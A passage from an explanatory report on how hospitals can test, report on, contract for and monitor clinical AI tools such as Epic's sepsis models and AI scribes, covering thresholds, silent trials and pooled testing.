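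False alarms are much easier to notice than missed cases, because each one interrupts somebody. Nobody complains about the missed cases, so staff complaints will tend to push a hospital towards a higher alert threshold, which causes more cases to be missed.

The first sepsis model has an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. The entry includes Mind Matters' *An Epic Failure* (2021), a press article about the Michigan study. The failure became public because researchers compared thousands of scores with what happened to the patients, and journalists then wrote about it.

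Regular counts are better than individual reports for tracking missed cases. Every quarter, a hospital could publish how many patients developed sepsis without an earlier alert, and how many of those got antibiotics late. Individual reports are better suited to faults that someone can see, such as a model that stops running after an update or an AI-written note that lists an allergy the patient doesn't have.

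### How published figures could mislead

Public reporting could make matters worse if vendors and hospitals published only the results they liked. Of the nine AUROCs that Lyons and colleagues found for version 1, the three best average 0.71 and the three worst 0.57. A vendor could truthfully report the first figure and a critic the second.

The usual remedy for selective reporting is to register a test before anyone knows its result, so that a missing result is noticeable. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations in general, would also have developers disclose tests they ran but didn't report, and say whether the results came from a different version than the one they released. A hospital that publishes a poor result can also look worse than one that never ran a test, so a register should include copies of the AI that haven't been tested and mark them as untested.

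Vendors could also aim for whichever number attracts the most attention. Mind Matters wrongly describes Epic's AUROC range of 0.76 to 0.83 as "76 percent to 83 percent accurate". If accuracy means the share of patients whom the model classified correctly, version 1 achieved it at Michigan:

(843 true alerts + 29,775 correctly left unflagged) ÷ 38,455 stays = 80%

A model that never flagged anyone would have scored 93%, because so few patients had sepsis.

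The number of flags per true case is a more practical measure, but it can be gamed too. In the largest outside study of Epic's end-of-life model, raising the threshold from 15 to 45 cut this number from about eight to fewer than five. It also cut the share of deaths flagged from 57% to 23%, so the model missed roughly 2,000 more deaths. Public reports therefore have to give the two figures together.

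Cost is a stronger objection for small hospitals, which often have no statistician. They could supply a few counts for a larger partner or a public body to combine, and should not have to write a document like Epic's briefs. Pooling ten hospitals with 20 sepsis cases each would cut the margin of error on a sensitivity of 60% from about 21 percentage points to about 7. The combined figure could still hide one hospital where the model fails, so the separate counts should stay available.

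The reports might also go unread, since ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the source attributes. But before the repeal, each organization decided who could see them, so ASTP/ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged clinicians to ask their hospital's leaders and record vendor to "show me the source attributes!" These access decisions may partly explain the low readership.

The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label, but shoppers can read a nutrition label before they buy. Publishing the documents that describe these attributes would at least let hospitals compare products. Elation Health, a smaller record vendor, already lists its documents in its online help centre (*Decision Support Interventions Regulatory Documentation*).

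Still, the Stanford researchers could not determine which facts help a hospital decide whether to use a model. That is a good reason to start with a short report and add to it only if readers need more.

### A minimum report

Seven lines would cover the problems that caused most of the confusion over Epic's models. The 2021 Michigan test shows what they would look like:

| Line | Version 1 of the sepsis model at Michigan |
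|---|---|
| Outcome definition | The CDC's surveillance rule, or a sepsis code plus two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours |
| Population | 38,455 adult hospital stays, December 2018 to October 2019, just under 7% with sepsis |
| Time window | Highest score in each stay, ignoring scores after onset |
| Alert threshold | 6 |
| Alerts per true case, with cases missed | About 8 flagged stays per true case; 1,709 of 2,552 cases missed |
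| Results by site | One health system, AUROC 0.63 (0.62 to 0.64) |
| Version date | Version 1, trained on records from 2013 to 2015 |

The outcome line should link to the exact rule. The time window has to make clear what counts as one alert, since the number of assessments per true case at Michigan was either eight or 109, depending on how alerts were counted.

Results by site should include every hospital in the test, whether its results were good or bad. The hospitals need not be named, since Lyons and colleagues' results were informative even though they identified hospitals only by letter. Anonymity would probably persuade more hospitals to take part, but patients then couldn't look up their own hospital's results. A reasonable compromise is to publish the names of hospitals that use a model and whether each has tested it, and let each hospital decide whether to attach its name to its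 result.

The vendor and each hospital or group of hospitals would report on their own tests, using the same seven lines. These reports should be public. Details of individual patients should stay with the hospital, the vendor and a patient safety organization, where staff can discuss mistakes freely.

Clinicians need much less information. For version 1 at Michigan, it would have been enough for them to know that about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis and that the model missed two in three sepsis cases. The first fact could appear beside the alert, but staff would have to learn the second in training because it matters most when no alert appears.

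## What can a hospital demand and test before it switches a tool on?

A hospital can complete all of such a report itself by running a silent trial before any alert reaches a nurse. For the trial, it needs rights that its contract may not include, such as access to every stored score and notice of new versions. A hospital has the most bargaining power before it signs or renews, so it should settle the contract before it plans the trial.

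### What to put in the contract

Hospitals can start from *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, which the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published in September 2025. The Joint Commission accredits hospitals, and CHAI once planned a network of assurance laboratories. They advise hospitals to ask how the vendor validated a tool and checked it for bias, and whether the vendor will tune or validate it on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. The contract talks should also cover who will monitor the tool, and the hospital should have a channel for learning about model changes.

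The guidance has much less on enforceable terms. It suggests that data agreements could cover rights over a model's outputs and local performance data. It recommends audit rights with penalties, but only for checking whether a vendor handles patient data as agreed, not whether the model works. It doesn't cover publishing results, switching a tool off without penalty or withholding payment. CHAI calls the recommendations "high-level" and leaves each organization to interpret them.

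Nobody seems to have published model clauses that fill these gaps, so a hospital has to draft its own. Six terms would protect a test and its results:

| Term | What it should secure | The risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| Score extraction | Every score with its time and model version, including scores too low to trigger an alert | The hospital can count false alarms but not missed cases |
| Publication | Freedom to publish the results next to the vendor's own figures | Other hospitals can't see whether the vendor's claim held up |
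| Sharing | Freedom to give other customers the results, test code and settings | Each customer repeats the work |
| Notice of changes | A warning before each new version, and time to test it | The results describe a model that is no longer running |
| Switching off | No fee, lost grant or loss of other features | Keeping a poor tool becomes cheaper than dropping it |
| Payment | No fee until the tool passes an agreed test | The hospital pays whether or not the tool works |

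The federal ban on gag clauses probably already protects a hospital's right to publish accuracy results. A written contract term would remove any doubt about whether that protection covers AI features the hospital licenses separately, and could also let the hospital quote from the model brief.

For tools that write text, notice of changes has to cover the underlying language model as well as the product built on it. Biro and colleagues, two of whom work for the AI scribe company Suki, think vendors are best placed to say which language model and version a tool uses. They add that vendors vary widely in how much they disclose, especially about the patients represented in their training data.

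A payment term needs numerical thresholds. For example, a hospital might owe the first fee for a sepsis score once the tool has flagged at least half of 150 sepsis cases before onset, with no more than ten flagged patients per true case. The hospital and the vendor would first have to agree on a definition of sepsis, or they would repeat the dispute over version 1. A payment term gives a hospital no leverage over a model that comes free with the record system, as Epic's first sepsis model did, but it would suit the newer tools that Epic charges for.

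Epic expects customers to tune and validate models before using them, so it has little basis for refusing them the scores and time they need to do so.

### Fix the rules, then run the model unseen

Before anyone looks at a score, the hospital should write down what counts as a case, when a case begins and how early a warning has to come. A team that sets these definitions afterwards can choose between very different results. Ostermayer and colleagues found that sensitivity in the Houston emergency departments almost tripled when they dropped the requirement that sepsis follow the alert within six hours.

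The window should depend on how long staff need to respond. In the Tufts Medicine trial, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, successful alerts from the second sepsis model came a median of two hours before sepsis began, and a quarter came no more than 45 minutes before. If a hospital needs an hour to examine a patient and get a blood result, many of those alerts would arrive too late to help.

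The hospital also has to decide in advance which patients to leave out of its test. The Tufts researchers excluded 119 hospitalizations because the first score appeared only as sepsis began. That is reasonable in a study of how well the scores rank patients, but a nurse would have had no warning in those cases. Counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity from 62% to about 56%.

The model then runs on live data with its scores hidden. Early on, staff should check that each input reaches the model, since a laboratory test stored under an unfamiliar local code could be missing. They should also look for gaps in the scores. Tufts excluded another 87 of almost 32,000 hospitalizations because scores were missing for an hour or more. A hospital with a less reliable data feed might find many more.

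The trial should end after a set number of cases, not weeks, because the number of cases determines how precisely the hospital can measure sensitivity. It also has to take place before staff come to depend on the alerts. A hospital that already uses version 1 of the sepsis model can leave it on and run version 2 silently beside it to compare the two on the same patients.

### Choose a threshold from the work it creates

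Consider a hospital with 5,000 emergency and inpatient encounters a year, 3% of which involve sepsis. It sees 150 cases. Suppose a high threshold catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 12% of the other patients, while a low threshold catches 80% and wrongly flags 20%. These rates are close to what Tufts found at a threshold of 25 and Mass General Brigham found at 9 in its silent trial. If a nurse spends 15 minutes on each flagged patient (an invented figure), a year looks like this:

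| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged | 90 | 120 |
| Cases missed | 60 | 30 |
| False alarms | 582 | 970 |
| Flagged patients per true case | 7.5 | 9.1 |
| Nurse time | 168 hours | 273 hours |

Lowering the threshold catches 30 more cases but adds 388 false alarms, or about 13 for each extra case. This is easy to miss if the hospital looks only at flagged patients per true case, which is only slightly worse at the low threshold. The hospital should lower the threshold only if one more early warning is worth about 13 unnecessary assessments.

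Decision curve analysis is a formal version of this comparison. It subtracts the cost of false alarms from the benefit of true ones:

net benefit = true alerts − (false alarms ÷ k)

Here k is the number of false alarms the hospital would accept to catch one case. If k is 9, the high threshold scores higher, 25 to 12. If k is 19, the low threshold scores higher, 69 to 59. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, a study by Mass General Brigham researchers, found that version 2 had a net benefit only when false alarms imposed little burden. A quick check by a nurse might meet that condition, but a course of antibiotics for every flagged patient would not.

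The right value of k therefore depends on who responds, as Epic argued to Jercich in its reply to the Michigan study.

The high threshold produces fewer than two flagged patients a day, but most of the work would fall on the emergency department. At all four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, alerts were most frequent just after patients arrived. The table also counts each patient only once, so nurses who had to answer every repeat alert would have more work than these figures show.

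### Check subgroups and decide when to stop

One threshold can suit some patients and fail others, even if the model ranks both groups well. The Tufts trial found this for age:

| Age | Sepsis cases | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 0.87 | 35% | 99% |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 0.86 | 59% | 91% |
| Over 69 | 550 | 0.75 | 67% | 68% |

The model missed almost two-thirds of the sepsis cases in the youngest group, which a hospital could not have seen from the overall sensitivity of 62%. The AUROC was higher in this group than in the other two, so the problem was probably the threshold rather than how the model ranked patients. Younger patients had so few false alarms that a hospital could lower the threshold for them and accept some more.

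The estimate for the youngest group has a margin of about 13 points either way because it is based on 54 cases. With the same mix of ages, the hospital with 150 cases would have about eight in that group, too few to detect anything but a gross failure. The hospital should still record the counts so it can add them up over several years or combine them with those from other hospitals.

The hospital also needs a stopping rule, written in advance, that specifies which results will keep the tool switched off. For example, a hospital that wants to be confident that the model catches at least half of sepsis cases might require the whole 95% confidence interval for the share caught to lie above 50%. With 150 sepsis cases, the model would then have to flag at least 87, or 58%.

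That rule protects well against a weak model, since one with a true sensitivity of 50% would pass only about 3% of the time. But a model with a true sensitivity of 60% would fail by chance more than a quarter of the time. A vendor could fairly object to losing its fee that way, so the contract might allow a longer trial when the result is close.

The hospital can also use the rule to stop a trial early if the model has flagged 15 or fewer of the first 40 cases, because a model with a true sensitivity of 60% would do that badly less than 1% of the time.

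### Keep checking after launch

The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI recommend more frequent checks for tools that inform clinical decisions than for those that help with paperwork, but leave the choice of measure to the hospital. Large systems can check accuracy every week, but a hospital with 150 sepsis cases a year sees about three a week, so the tool's measured sensitivity would vary widely from week to week by chance.

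The hospital can count alerts instead. The high threshold would flag about 13 patients a week, and a sustained rise to 25 would be obvious within a month. Staff would then have to find out whether the cause was a new version, a change in the patients, a broken data feed or something else. The hospital can review sensitivity once a year, but a fall in sensitivity wouldn't prove that the model had got worse, because live alerts can change the outcomes used to judge it.

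Each new version should go through a short silent run before it replaces the old one. The hospital also needs a rule for when to switch a live tool off, such as when it flags more than 12 patients per true case over six months. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in JAMA, recommends that staff report individual failures through the system they already use for patient safety.

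None of these steps tests whether the alerts help patients. To test that, a hospital could switch the alerts on for a random half of its patients, as MetroHealth did, and compare how the two groups fare.

### When the hospital is small

After a year and 150 cases, the hospital in the example would know the model's sensitivity only roughly. A measured 60% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, giving a range from 52% to 68%. A three-month trial would double the margin to about 16 points. Reducing it to 5 points would require about 370 cases, which would take two and a half years.

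Many small hospitals would find it even harder. In the Mass General Brigham study, sepsis occurred in 2.9% of all encounters but only 0.9% of those at its two critical access hospitals. At that rate, 5,000 encounters would include only 45 cases, and the margin would be 14 points. Staff would see more false alarms for each true one. If the model still caught 60% of cases and wrongly flagged 12% of other patients, staff would assess 23 patients to find one with sepsis, compared with 7.5 before. The real number might be lower, because patients at small hospitals are often less ill and a model may wrongly flag fewer of them.

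The false alarm rate is much easier to measure, because almost every patient contributes to it. After one month, the hospital would have about 400 encounters without sepsis, enough to measure a false alarm rate of 12% to within about 3 points. A small hospital can therefore learn fairly quickly how much work a threshold creates, even though it needs years to learn how many cases the threshold misses.

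A year is a long time to withhold an alert that might help patients, so a small hospital could instead run the model silently for two or three months, fix any data faults and choose a threshold its staff can cope with. It would use an estimate of sensitivity from larger hospitals with similar patients, then check it against its own cases as they accumulate. This rough estimate is better than the vendor's figure alone, but it may not hold at the small hospital, since version 1's performance varied widely even within one hospital network.

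Localization is even harder than testing. This hospital would need seven years to collect the 35,000 encounters Epic recommends, then another year of patients to test the localized model, because testing a model on the records used to train it would overstate its performance. Mass General Brigham collected about 250,000 encounters for the same purpose in five months.

### How McLeod Health compared four scribes

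A hospital without a research department can still run a demanding comparison of AI tools. McLeod Health, a nonprofit system with seven hospitals in North and South Carolina, tested four AI scribes in 2024. Its chief medical informatics officer, who led the project, describes it in *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* (Frost, 2026).

McLeod wrote 15 scripts for visits in family medicine, cardiology and general surgery. Staff played the patients, and three McLeod physicians conducted the visits, which included difficult accents, interruptions and relatives who contradicted the patients. Three vendors recorded in the room and had to hand over their unedited notes immediately. The fourth worked from recordings, and McLeod later dropped it over its price and contract terms.

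Twenty-five reviewers, including doctors and billing staff, then ranked the notes without knowing which vendor had produced them. Vendor 1 won with 57 points, ahead of vendor 2 with 44 and vendor 3 with 25. The simulated visits took several hours over two days, which many hospitals could manage. However, the published result only ranks the notes by preference. It doesn't count omissions or invented facts, so even the winning notes could have contained serious errors.

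The top two vendors then demonstrated their products inside Epic, and 90% of the nearly 20 physicians who saw both supported vendor 2. Reviewers liked its extra features, such as voice commands, chart summaries and help with billing codes. McLeod cancelled its planned side-by-side trial of the two products and chose vendor 2.

The demonstrations were the weakest part of the process, because the vendors' own staff played the clinician while McLeod's physicians watched. The product with the lower-rated notes won on its features, and its maker had chosen how to present them. McLeod may still have chosen well, because a doctor has to use the whole product, not just read its notes. The cancelled trial would have tested that with McLeod's own clinicians in control.

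McLeod then piloted Vendor 2's tool for 90 days. It trained 49 clinicians, of whom 39 adopted the tool, and analyzed results for 23. Median time on notes fell from 2.8 to 2.0 minutes per appointment. After-hours work fell from 5.6 to 3.6 hours every four weeks, though that drop could be due to chance.

The pilot had no control group, and its design favoured the tool. McLeod invited only clinicians in the top 30% for documentation efficiency, then analyzed only those who used the scribe in more than a fifth of their visits. In the randomized trial at UCLA, physicians without a scribe also got faster, by almost half as much as those with Nabla. Some of the improvement at McLeod may also have happened without the tool.

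McLeod also projected $2,629 a month in extra revenue per clinician. Only $379 of that came from billing for more complex visits, and the rest came from an 8.5% rise in visits by established patients. McLeod's leaders had asked clinicians to use any time they saved to cut after-hours work, not to see more patients. Frost acknowledges that the time of year could have contributed to the rise in visits. The projection also doesn't include the full cost of the tool.

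The paper doesn't name the vendors, but it thanks Suki's staff for data used in the billing and revenue analysis, so Suki was presumably the winner. A co-author checked those data against McLeod's own records and found no discrepancies. Frost has since received, and may have accepted, an invitation to join the winning vendor's advisory board, which is a potential conflict of interest. Without the other vendors' names, other hospitals can't find out whose notes the reviewers liked best.

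McLeod set no pass mark for the pilot. It decided to expand after weighing costs against how useful clinicians found the tool. A pass mark set in advance would have made that decision easier to check. But McLeod did use the results to negotiate. It paid no usage fees during the pilot, and afterwards it got a usage-based price with a monthly cap, which removed the risk of paying for idle licences.

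### Does one customer have any leverage?

McLeod could bargain because other companies wanted the contract. A hospital that asks Epic for better terms on a built-in tool can't threaten to leave the record system, and Epic has little reason to write a special contract for one small customer. This lack of bargaining power is the most serious objection to relying on buyers to demand evidence.

A hospital can usually extract scores from its own database, run a model silently, turn off a feature and publish how accurate the alerts were without asking the vendor for new terms. But it needs the vendor's agreement to get advance notice of changes, tie payment to results or share a model brief.

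A hospital can also replace a single tool without replacing the record system, and having a credible alternative gives it something to bargain with. The four-system study notes that several other sepsis models have had higher reported AUROCs than Epic's second version. One of them is Duke Health's Sepsis Watch. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 emergency department encounters at Summa Health, a community health system, and found AUROCs from 0.91 to 0.96. The test was not independent, because Duke's own team took part. A hospital would also have to connect the model to its records.

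The Joint Commission has so far put only light pressure on vendors. In June 2026 it launched a voluntary certification based on its guidance, according to Digital Health Insights (2026). The trade magazine 24x7 reports that the certification covers a hospital's governance and monitoring but does not validate any product. Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey became the first to earn it that August, according to Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). If many hospitals sought certification, vendors would get the same questions from all of them and might start publishing the answers.

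Hospitals could also negotiate together. Small providers already share record systems. In 2018, 96 organizations that ran community health centres used one Epic system through OCHIN, a nonprofit network, according to *Adoption of shared decision-making and clinical decision support*. A network like that could test a feature once and refuse it for all its members. But there seems to be no published case of a purchasing group winning test rights or payment terms for AI from a dominant record vendor. Size alone may not be enough, since a group with all its members on one platform would find it even harder to leave.

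Government money has been more effective at changing what hospitals do. Under the federal "meaningful use" programme, Medicare and Medicaid tied payments to how hospitals used certified records. The programme reached more hospitals and vendors at once than any purchasing group could. *Association of Electronic Health Record Use Above Meaningful Use Thresholds* covers 2,362 hospitals, which used 165 record vendors among them and had reported meeting the programme's requirements for an average of 4.7 years.

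The same study found that, on average, hospitals gave 90% of patients electronic access to their records, but only 12% of patients used it. A rule that required a local test for every sepsis model could likewise produce thousands of reports that nobody reads. It could also penalize small hospitals that lack statisticians, unless the government paid for the work. The government has just repealed its disclosure rule for predictive tools, so it seems unlikely to impose a stricter one soon.

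Shared testing has the most direct evidence behind it. The four-system study showed that separate organizations can follow one protocol without exchanging patient records. Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals together had only 102 sepsis cases during the trial, but they got a full evaluation because they were part of a larger system. The model's AUROC at those two hospitals was 0.89, the same as for the whole system. Neither study shows that independent small hospitals would organize such a test themselves, since large academic centres did the testing in both.

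Ten hospitals like the one in the example would together have 1,500 sepsis cases a year, enough to measure a sensitivity of 60% to within about 2.5 percentage points. Each hospital could then compare its own result with the group's. If the tool caught about 60% of cases at nine hospitals and 40% at the tenth, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and the tenth would know to look for a fault in its data or choose a different threshold.

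Seven such hospitals could also pool their data to collect Epic's 35,000 encounters in one year, instead of the seven years one would need alone. The resulting model would fit the group's average patient rather than any one hospital's, so each hospital would still need to set its own threshold. The hospitals would need Epic's agreement to train a shared copy, so they have good reason to put the request in the contract.
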